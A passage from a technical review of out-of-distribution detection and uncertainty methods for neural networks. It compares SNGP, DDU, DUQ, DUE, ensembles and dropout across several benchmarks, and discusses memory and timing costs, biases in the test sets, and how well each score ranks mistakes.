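A distance-based output layer can be combined with an ensemble. Liu and colleagues compared ensembles of ten SNGP networks with ensembles of ten ordinary networks and with ten dropout passes. They tested them on images, chatbot requests and DNA sequences. The chatbot handles 150 kinds of query, and requests outside its scope were the novel inputs. The DNA sequences came from ten classes of bacteria, and sequences from 60 more recently discovered classes were the novel inputs. The table shows the AUROCs.

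| Training data | Novel data | Ordinary network | Dropout | SNGP | Ensemble | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.946 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Chatbot requests | Out-of-scope requests | 0.897 | 0.938 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
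| Bacterial DNA | Newer bacteria | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.687 |

A single SNGP network detected house numbers better than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, but the ensemble did better on both near-OOD pairs. The two were nearly equal on text and DNA. Monte Carlo dropout gave a clear improvement only on text, and it did worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

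The SNGP ensemble was best on five of the six pairs, and on the sixth it trailed by less than the variation between runs. This suggests that ensembling and distance in one network's feature space each capture something the other misses. Most of the improvement over the ordinary ensemble came from the Gaussian process layer. On CIFAR-10, ensembles with that layer but no spectral normalization reached 0.970 against house numbers and 0.920 against CIFAR-100.

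Better training can make a single network rival an ensemble. One SNGP network trained on CIFAR-10 with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, reached an AUROC of 0.976 against house numbers and 0.925 against CIFAR-100. The ensemble of ten SNGP networks, trained without AugMix, scored lower on both. When CIFAR-100 was the training set, the single network scored higher than the ensemble against house numbers (0.870 versus 0.838) but lower against CIFAR-10 (0.798 versus 0.819).

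### ImageNet-O and its selection bias

DDU's most impressive win was on ImageNet, where Mukhoti and colleagues compared it with ensembles of three networks, using ImageNet-O as the novel data. The ensemble scores in the table are for mutual information, which did better than total entropy for all three architectures.

| Architecture | Softmax entropy | Ensemble | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.624 | 0.713 |
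| Wide ResNet-50 | 0.527 | 0.648 | 0.731 |
| VGG-16 | 0.507 | 0.606 | 0.543 |

ImageNet-O puts softmax scores at a severe disadvantage because it consists of novel images on which softmax confidence had already failed. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the dataset by removing the thousand training classes from a larger ImageNet collection, keeping only images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a training class with high confidence, and picking the best of these by hand.

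Suppose a softmax detector and a density detector each miss 100 of 1,000 novel images, and their mistakes are independent. If both are then tested only on the 100 images that the softmax detector missed, the softmax detector detects none and the density detector detects about 90. The filtered set makes the softmax detector look useless, even though the two detectors were equally good on the original images.

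The bias also affects networks other than the one used to select the images. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which describes the same procedure, reports that images chosen to fool a ResNet-50 reliably fool other networks too, although it reports this for a companion set of misclassified images. The softmax results are consistent with this, since all three architectures scored close to chance. An ensemble combines softmax outputs, so the bias probably puts it at some disadvantage too. DDU's lead of 0.09 with the ResNet-50 shows that feature density can detect images that softmax confidence misses, but the lead may not hold for novel images collected without the filter.

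The filter does not explain the VGG-16 result, where the ensemble did better despite its disadvantage. VGG-16 lacks residual connections, and Mukhoti and colleagues take DDU's failure on it as evidence that feature density needs a suitable feature extractor. An ensemble evidently depends less on the architecture.

### A medical regression test

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUE with both older methods on a regression problem. The data derive from the Infant Health and Development Program and cover about 750 people. The model predicts how much a treatment would change each person's outcome and refers the most uncertain cases to an expert. The table shows the average error (root mean square) on the remaining cases. In the shifted version, the people in the test data differ more from those in the training data.

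| Method | 10% referred at random | 10% referred by uncertainty | Shifted data, 50% referred at random | Shifted data, 50% referred by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

DUE had the lowest error throughout, but part of its advantage came from better predictions, since its error was also lowest when the referrals were random. On the original data, choosing the referrals by uncertainty cut error by 47% for DUE, 33% for the ensemble and 31% for dropout. On the shifted data, it cut error by 45% for dropout, 36% for DUE and 32% for the ensemble.

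### Training and running time

Single-pass methods always save time when making predictions, but not always during training. With its gradient penalty, DUQ took 103 seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, while an ensemble of five ordinary networks took 105 seconds. Over the full 75 passes, both needed a little over two hours, compared with 26 minutes for a single network. Once trained, DUQ was 25% slower than one ordinary network but about four times faster than the ensemble.

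Methods that use spectral normalization take much less time to train. In the DUE experiments, DUE and SNGP took about as long to train as an ordinary Wide ResNet, while DUQ took 3.5 times as long and the ensemble five times as long. SNGP slows predictions somewhat. In its original tests, it took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary network, 27 for ten dropout passes and 38 for an ensemble of ten networks.

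Running time matters most with large networks. Mukhoti and colleagues timed a semantic segmentation network:

| Method | Runs of a network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 275 ms |
| DDU | 1 | 264 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 876 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 | 1,577 ms |

DDU adds a density calculation to an ordinary network, so it is unlikely to be truly faster than one. The 11-millisecond difference probably reflects how the two programs ran. Dropout was slower than the ensemble mainly because it used five runs instead of three. Each run took 315 milliseconds for dropout and 292 for the ensemble. An ensemble's networks can run at the same time on separate processors, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

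### Memory

An ensemble of five networks stores five sets of weights, while dropout stores one. Single-pass methods store one network plus some statistics, which are small for a problem with ten classes. But DDU stores a covariance matrix for each class, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, its covariances have 4.2 billion entries and take 16.8 gigabytes at four bytes each.

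| Stored item | Memory |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 0.1 GB |
| Five ResNet-50s | 0.5 GB |
| SNGP's shared matrix for 1,024 random features | 0.004 GB |
| One covariance shared by all classes | 0.017 GB |
| One covariance per class (DDU) | 16.8 GB |

DDU therefore needs more than thirty times as much memory as an ensemble of five. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so storing only half of each would reduce the total to 8.4 gigabytes, which is still far more than the networks need. The density calculation also takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image if it uses every entry of every matrix, roughly as many as the ResNet-50 itself.

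Liu and colleagues call methods such as DDU and DUE "computationally prohibitive" for problems with many classes. That is too strong for DDU, since Mukhoti and colleagues ran it on ImageNet. But on ImageNet, DDU's claimed savings over an ensemble hold only for computation, not for memory.

### Which method suits which constraint

An ensemble is the best choice if accuracy matters most and there is enough computing power to run several networks. Among these methods, only ensembles improved accuracy fairly consistently. On CIFAR-100, five networks classified 82.8% of images correctly, compared with 80.3% for one ordinary network and 81.0% for DDU. On ImageNet, ten networks reached 77.9%, compared with 76.2% for one and 76.1% for SNGP. But an ensemble of three segmentation networks was no more accurate than one network. Giving each member of an ensemble a Gaussian process layer also improved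 detection, with little extra computation.

If the network can be run only once per input and there are few classes, DDU is a good option for a network with residual connections. It had the best detection results of the single-pass methods in its own paper's tests. SNGP is more practical with hundreds of classes, because its shared matrix does not grow with the number of classes. DUE suits regression, which neither DUQ nor DDU's class densities can handle. DUQ is harder to recommend, because training it with the penalty takes about as long as training five networks and it was less accurate than an ordinary network.

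If retraining is impossible, the choice is between a Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance and Monte Carlo dropout. The Mahalanobis distance needs one pass through the training data and 17 megabytes of storage at ImageNet's size. Monte Carlo dropout needs neither if the network already contains dropout layers, but it multiplies the running time and improved the detection of novel images only a little in Liu and colleagues' tests. If there is time to train an ensemble, it is the safer choice for an architecture such as VGG-16, whose features may collapse.

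## Results on out-of-distribution benchmarks

Most comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own method, and a method's AUROC can differ between papers by more than its claimed advantage. Benchmarks that run many methods under one protocol avoid part of this problem. No score has performed best in every setting of these benchmarks, and changing the network can affect results more than changing the score.

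### How OpenOOD tests a detector

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests about 40 detection methods on four image-classification tasks. It also surveys more than a hundred recent papers and finds little consistency in which in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets researchers paired. Some papers used resized images with obvious artefacts, which a detector could flag by the artefacts alone, regardless of the images' content.

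| Training data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories that are easy to confuse with ImageNet classes. Textures shows surface patterns, Places365 shows scenes, and the iNaturalist test set shows plants.

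For the two CIFAR tasks, Zhang and colleagues separated near-OOD from far-OOD test sets by content. The near sets show specific objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, patterns or scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too diverse for this rule, so they grouped its test sets by their difficulty for existing detectors. The finding that near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection on ImageNet therefore follows from how the sets were grouped.

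The benchmark computes an AUROC for each OOD test set and averages the results within the near and far groups. It uses three training runs for every task except full ImageNet, where most methods share one public pretrained network. Many scores have adjustable settings, which Zhang and colleagues tune on OOD images whose categories do not appear in the test sets. This is stricter than tuning on the test source, as Lee and colleagues did for the Mahalanobis distance. But the tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet, which are also test sources, so tuned scores still benefit from information that a deployed detector would not have.

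### Feature distances against logits

The table compares scores computed from logits with scores computed from features. ASH removes the weakest activations in a late layer, rescales the rest and scores the resulting logits. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's feature vector to one of the closest training feature vectors. ViM adds a term to the logits that measures the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features.

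| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Largest logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
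| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |

On CIFAR-10, feature distances did best. On ImageNet, ASH had the highest AUROC on both near and far sets, although on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than the plain softmax probability. The nearest-neighbour score and ViM beat softmax on far ImageNet sets but did worse than it on near ones. The plain Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on near ImageNet sets. The relative version made up most of the shortfall, but was still slightly worse than softmax on the 200-class ImageNet task, with AUROCs of 0.826 on near sets and 0.881 on far sets, compared with 0.833 and 0.901 for softmax.

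The version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers fell furthest below its original results. Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.991 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, after tuning on house numbers. In OpenOOD, the method averaged 0.739 over the four far sets and 0.604 over the near ones. The networks and test sets differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap, but a score is of little use if it has to be tuned in advance on the right kind of novel input.

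These figures are from 2023, before Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the length of the feature vector. In more recent tests on 47 ImageNet networks, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that Mahalanobis++ was the best of their scores in 34% of cases, more often than any other. The plain Mahalanobis distance was best in 6%. Feature covariance is therefore competitive on ImageNet again, but Mahalanobis++ is still a poor default for the roughly two thirds of cases where it was not the best score.

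### Which scores suit which features

In their main experiment, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores to examine why rankings change. They tested the scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They varied the training method and the training set, which was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes, CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, or Tiny ImageNet. They ran each combination five times.

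The design differs from OpenOOD's in two ways. First, the researchers measured how far each OOD set lies from the training set in the feature space of CLIP, a large pretrained model, and used these distances to form near, middle and far groups. Images of house numbers are in the middle group for CIFAR but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. Second, they reported every score that was statistically indistinguishable from the best, instead of a single winner. They measured quality by the error among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, so their results can't be compared directly with AUROCs.

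| Distance from training data | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

Energy is a smooth version of the largest logit. CTM compares the direction of a feature vector with the directions of the class means, fDBD measures its distance from the decision boundaries, and NNGuide combines energy with similarity to the nearest training features. On VGG-13, logits were therefore enough to detect near out-of-distribution inputs, while scores that also use the geometry of the features worked better on far ones.

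On the transformer, several of the best-performing methods remove a feature vector's projection onto the directions in which the training features vary most, then measure how much of the vector remains. Computing this remainder uses the same covariance matrix as the Mahalanobis distance, but the remainder ignores the directions of greatest variation.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse. In VGG-13, the class means were almost perfectly aligned with the weights of the output layer, with a misalignment of 0.03 to 0.13, compared with 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformers. When features have nearly collapsed onto the class means, the direction of the nearest mean gives a detector most of the information it needs. The transformers apparently keep other feature directions from pretraining, and novel inputs can show up along them. But VGG-13 and the transformers differ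 in both architecture and pretraining, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. One of the OOD sets, a resized version of the scene dataset LSUN, is among those that Zhang and colleagues exclude because of artefacts.

If geometry determines which score works, one should be able to choose a score without any OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used VGG-13 networks to train a predictor that takes eight measurements of neural collapse and returns a shortlist of promising scores, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. Compared with CTM, the strongest fixed choice, the best score on the shortlist reduced the shortfall from the best score overall by 55% on near inputs, 75% on middle ones and 80% on far ones.

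That comparison overstates how well the predictor works, because each shortlist contained about eight of the 22 scores and was judged by the best of them, which a user would still have to identify. Random shortlists of the same size achieved 54% of the improvement on near inputs, 81% on middle ones and 55% on far ones. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist. Geometry and ranking seem to be linked, but the link does not yet give a general way to choose a detector.

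### Single-pass methods in probly

OpenOOD's main results do not include DUQ, SNGP or DDU, but a benchmark published in November 2026 does. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduced a software library of the same name and used it to compare 23 methods, mostly with the settings from the original papers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three runs.

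| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not reported | not reported |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 100 passes | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
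| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU matched the ensemble using a tenth as many networks, which supports its developers' own results. DUQ and SNGP did worse than an ordinary network. On ImageNet, DDU did much worse than the ordinary network on near inputs and only 0.02 better on far ones. By contrast, DDU had beaten ensembles on ImageNet-O, a test set selected in a way that put softmax scores at a disadvantage.

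DDU's covariances are a likely cause of its failure on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, which has fewer images per class than a ResNet-50 has features. The networks also started from ordinary pretrained weights, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues trained theirs with spectral normalization. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU, DUQ and DUE as top-tier for OOD detection. The new results support this rating for DDU on CIFAR-10, but not for DUQ or for DDU on ImageNet.

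SNGP's result is harder to interpret because Hofman and colleagues used a different score from the original. They drew 100 random sets of logits from the Gaussian process and computed the mutual information, while Liu and colleagues had mainly used the largest probability. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage on ImageNet because all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and could differ only through randomness in fine-tuning.

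The last row of the table shows the effect of changing only the score. The credal score uses the same ten trained networks. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gave, then measures the gap between the lowest and highest entropy possible within those ranges. This raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.017 on near CIFAR-10 inputs and 0.024 on far ones, more than the difference between the ensemble and DDU.

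A poor choice of score can lower AUROC far more. Hofman and colleagues also tried an epistemic score that is zero whenever all the sampled predictions agree on the most likely class. With this score, SNGP's AUROC on NINCO fell from 0.822 to 0.520. The ensemble's fell only from 0.849 to 0.780, because its members disagree more often.

### Pretraining can help or hurt

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, one of the near sets in OpenOOD and probly, and used it to test 11 scores on a wide range of ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, averaged over NINCO's 64 categories. ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 categories, and JFT is a collection of 300 million images.

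| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.4% | 72.4% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 77.9% |
| Vision transformer | None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Vision transformer | CLIP | 86.2% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 53.7% | 61.4% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 62.7% |
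| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 54.6% | 66.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

With the transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector in the whole study, but with ResNet-50 it was among the worst. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k more than halved its miss rate. Pretraining with CLIP gave almost the same accuracy but hardly any of this benefit, and pretraining on JFT made the distance a much worse detector. High accuracy evidently does not guarantee that distances in feature space are meaningful. The relative Mahalanobis distance was less sensitive to the network and was one of the few scores that beat softmax fairly consistently.

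Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much ImageNet-21k pretraining helped between NINCO categories that overlap with ImageNet-21k and those that do not. They compared the two groups because a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has already seen the overlapping categories, so these are not really novel to it.

The best score also depends on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH, the best score on an ImageNet ResNet-50, did considerably worse on transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better on them. The transformers in their test were about five percentage points more accurate than the ResNet but not clearly better at detection. However, a simple classifier trained on features from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, detected novel images better than a conventionally trained transformer in every comparison they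 made.

### Training recipes and outlier data

Even with the same architecture, changing the training recipe can affect AUROC as much as changing the score. On ImageNet, training with AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result in OpenOOD at the time. AugMix added only 0.015 when the score was the largest softmax probability. On the 200-class ImageNet task, RegMixup, another form of augmentation, raised the softmax score's AUROC from 0.833 to 0.841 but lowered ASH's from 0.824 to 0.794.

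According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s, each trained with a different recipe, and found that no detector was best for all recipes. The average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularization. Choosing a recipe only for accuracy may therefore make detection worse.

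Some methods change the training to improve detection. LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.880 to 0.923 for near out-of-distribution inputs and from 0.907 to 0.967 for far ones. On ImageNet, however, its AUROC for near inputs was 0.746, below the 0.760 of an ordinary network with a softmax score.

Outlier exposure trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of OOD images. For CIFAR-100, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883, the best result of any method. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.814, below the 0.829 that the relative Mahalanobis distance reached without outlier data. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The benefit of outlier exposure therefore depends on how closely the test images resemble the training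 outliers.

### Test images that show known classes

Many images in the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet contain an object from one of the thousand training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues counted such images in a random sample of 400 from each set. Some sets had categories that overlap with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield" with "hay". In other sets, the known object was incidental, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

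A simple calculation shows how this limits AUROC. Suppose a share c of the test images show known classes and score like familiar images, and the detector has an AUROC of A on the rest. The measured AUROC is then

(1 − c) A + 0.5 c

A perfect detector (A = 1) would reach only 1 − c/2.

| OOD test set | Images that show known classes | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
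| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

SSB-hard makes up half of the near-OOD average for ImageNet in both OpenOOD and probly. In probly, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO. Much of SSB-hard's apparent difficulty may come from contamination, because under the assumption above, 0.717 on the full set corresponds to 0.87 on the novel images.

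The assumption is only approximate, because a known object in the background does not make an image typical of its class. Under the same assumption, a perfect detector would average about 0.95 over OpenOOD's three far ImageNet sets, but ASH reached 0.957. ASH probably treats some of the known-class images as novel, which raises its score.

Contamination of OOD test sets with objects from the training classes penalises better detectors more. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges, a training class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, and its confidence counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for detecting a novel image. When the researchers removed such images from Species, an OOD set of wildlife photographs, a transformer's miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with the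 softmax score and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance.

NINCO contains 5,879 images, each checked individually. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-curated alternative with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### What a high AUROC supports

An AUROC of 0.95 on one pair of datasets means that, with this network and these datasets, the score ranks a random OOD image above a random familiar test image 95% of the time. It can also justify choosing one score over another for similar inputs, if both AUROCs come from the same protocol and differ by more than the variation between runs.

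Average AUROC is a poor guide to how well a detector handles any particular kind of novel input, even within the same test set. The transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.950 on NINCO, but at the usual threshold it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals could be distinguished, since a transformer trained to recognise the ImageNet-21k categories correctly identified 92% of them.

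A detector can do well on difficult images and still fail on trivial ones. With the Mahalanobis distance, a ConvNeXt network pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an AUROC of about 0.9 on NINCO but accepted every completely black, white or grey image as familiar, so it would miss a covered or broken camera. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance failed several such synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

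Detection results also depend on which images count as familiar. OpenOOD's standard tests use clean photographs much like the training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that adds blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the familiar images. On near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, the AUROC of the softmax score fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other detectors lost more than 0.10. The network classified only 54% of this broader familiar set correctly, so whether flagging the added pictures is a mistake depends on the detector's purpose.

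## Whether the scores track errors and missing knowledge

A good OOD detector may still be poor at catching mistakes. A network can correctly label a blurred truck even if it never saw a blurred picture in training, and it can mislabel an ordinary picture. Users who want warnings of wrong answers therefore need a different test, one that checks whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Another test is whether the score measures epistemic uncertainty, as the developers of single-pass methods intend.

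### Measuring how well a score ranks mistakes

Postels and colleagues checked only whether the score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. They measured this with AUROC, using wrong answers in place of OOD inputs, and with the relative area under the lift curve, which they also used in their experiments on constraint strength. If a classifier gives probabilities, one can also check whether answers given 80% are right 80% of the time, but a feature distance is not a probability.

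To compute it, sort the N predictions from least to most uncertain. Write F_i for the accuracy of the first i predictions and F for the accuracy of all of them. The area under the lift curve is

AULC = (1/N) Σ_i F_i / F − 1

Dividing this by the value for a perfect ordering gives the relative area, or relative lift, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one.

Suppose a score ranks four predictions from most to least certain, and only the third is wrong. The running accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, which gives an AULC of 0.14. A perfect ranking would put the wrong prediction last and give an AULC of 0.25, so the relative lift is 0.14/0.25 = 0.56. If the score ranked the wrong prediction first, the relative lift would be −1.44.

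### Corrupted photographs

Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. These are copies of the original test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption, they pooled the clean images with the corrupted images from all five levels. The table shows averages over the 15 kinds and five training runs. MIR is the method that reconstructs the input from the features.

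| Method | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C | Relative lift, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C | Relative lift, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
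| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | no result | no result |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

SNGP was the only single-pass method that beat softmax entropy on both measures and both datasets. DDU did worst, although its network was as accurate as the ordinary one on clean images.

Postels and colleagues point out that SNGP derives its uncertainty from its predictions, while DDU's feature density does not use them. Density therefore ranks ambiguous digits in dense regions as too certain, and oddly lit trucks that the network classifies correctly as too uncertain.

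When Mukhoti and colleagues treated the same kind of corrupted images as novel inputs, DDU detected them better than SNGP or softmax entropy did. The two findings are compatible. Suppose half the images are corrupted, and the network correctly classifies 96% of the clean images and 79% of the corrupted ones. A score that perfectly separates clean from corrupted images has an AUROC of 1 for detecting corruption but only 0.69 for detecting mistakes, because the network still classifies most corrupted images correctly.

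Results on the two tasks also differ for clean ImageNet images. Hofman and colleagues measured how accuracy improves as a network rejects its most uncertain inputs. They found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive with more elaborate methods on this measure, although ensembles clearly beat it at far-OOD detection.

### Street scenes and simulated driving

Postels and colleagues repeated the test on semantic segmentation, where the network's label for each pixel is either right or wrong. One test set was Cityscapes-C, which consists of real street scenes with the same 15 kinds of corruption. The other came from the driving simulator CARLA. There, the networks trained on midday scenes and were tested on scenes with rain or with the sun gradually lowered to below the horizon.

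| Method | AUROC, Cityscapes-C | Relative lift, Cityscapes-C | AUROC, simulator | Relative lift, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

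In the simulator, DDU did slightly worse than chance, so its density did not help find mislabelled pixels. Postels and colleagues say that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but in the simulator it was slightly behind on both measures, and dropout was also behind. Softmax entropy, which needs no extra computation, was hard to beat on the more realistic of the two shifts.

### Why DDU did well on Pascal VOC

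Mukhoti and colleagues report the opposite result for segmentation. On Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, DDU's density did better than softmax entropy, five dropout passes and an ensemble of three networks. They calculated three measures over a range of thresholds:

- the share of certain pixels that are correct;
- the share of wrong pixels that are uncertain;
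- the share of all pixels that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain.

For example, suppose 10 of 100 pixels are wrong, and the threshold marks 20 pixels as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones. Of the 80 certain pixels, 78 are correct, so the first measure is 0.975. The second is 0.8 and the third is 0.86. If two methods are equally accurate and mark the same number of pixels as uncertain, the one that catches more wrong pixels scores higher on all three measures. The four methods had almost the same segmentation quality, so DDU's wins on all three measures are little more evidence than a win on one.

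The most likely reason for that one win is that Pascal VOC's validation images come from the same source as its training images, while Postels and colleagues deliberately changed the images. Results from Paplhám and colleagues on clean CIFAR-10 images fit this explanation. They measured how well each score orders images by the chance of a wrong answer, on a scale from 0 for a perfect ordering to 1 for a random one. DDU's density scored 0.311, slightly better than the same network's softmax output (0.340) but worse than an ensemble's averaged predictions (0.275).

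On familiar images, low density may mostly indicate atypical examples, which are also harder to classify. When the lighting changes, the features of every pixel may shift, including pixels the network still labels correctly, so density would no longer predict mistakes. This is a conjecture, because the studies also used different networks and datasets.

DDU's developers recommend checking density first and distrusting the prediction if density is low. If density is high, softmax entropy then shows whether the input is ambiguous. Postels and colleagues scored DDU by density alone, so their results are stronger evidence against density as an error detector than against the complete procedure.

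### Does density measure missing knowledge?

Mukhoti and colleagues give two main arguments that density measures epistemic uncertainty. The first is that when they increased the training set from 1% to 10% of Dirty-MNIST, their mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, density at the test digits rose but softmax entropy did not.

Much of the rise in density probably came from better covariance estimates, not from the network learning about particular digits. Their plot of log densities extends to about −8 × 10¹⁴, whereas those in their main Dirty-MNIST experiment are in the thousands at most. Values this extreme occur when an estimated covariance has almost no variance in some directions. Dirty-MNIST has about 120,000 training digits, so 1% gives about 120 per class, far fewer than the 512 features of the ResNet-18 they used, while 10% gives about 1,200 per class.

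Once the covariance is well estimated, more data from the same source barely changes the density. Suppose one truck photograph in a thousand was taken at night. Night photographs have the same low density whether the training set contains ten of them or ten thousand, although the network can learn far more from ten thousand. SNGP's variance falls as similar examples accumulate, so in this respect it is closer to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

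The second argument comes from active learning. On Dirty-MNIST, using density to choose which digits to label worked much better than using softmax entropy. SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16 network also did significantly worse than DDU on this task. On CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues added 500 images at a time until they had 20,000, and DDU was competitive with an ensemble of three models.

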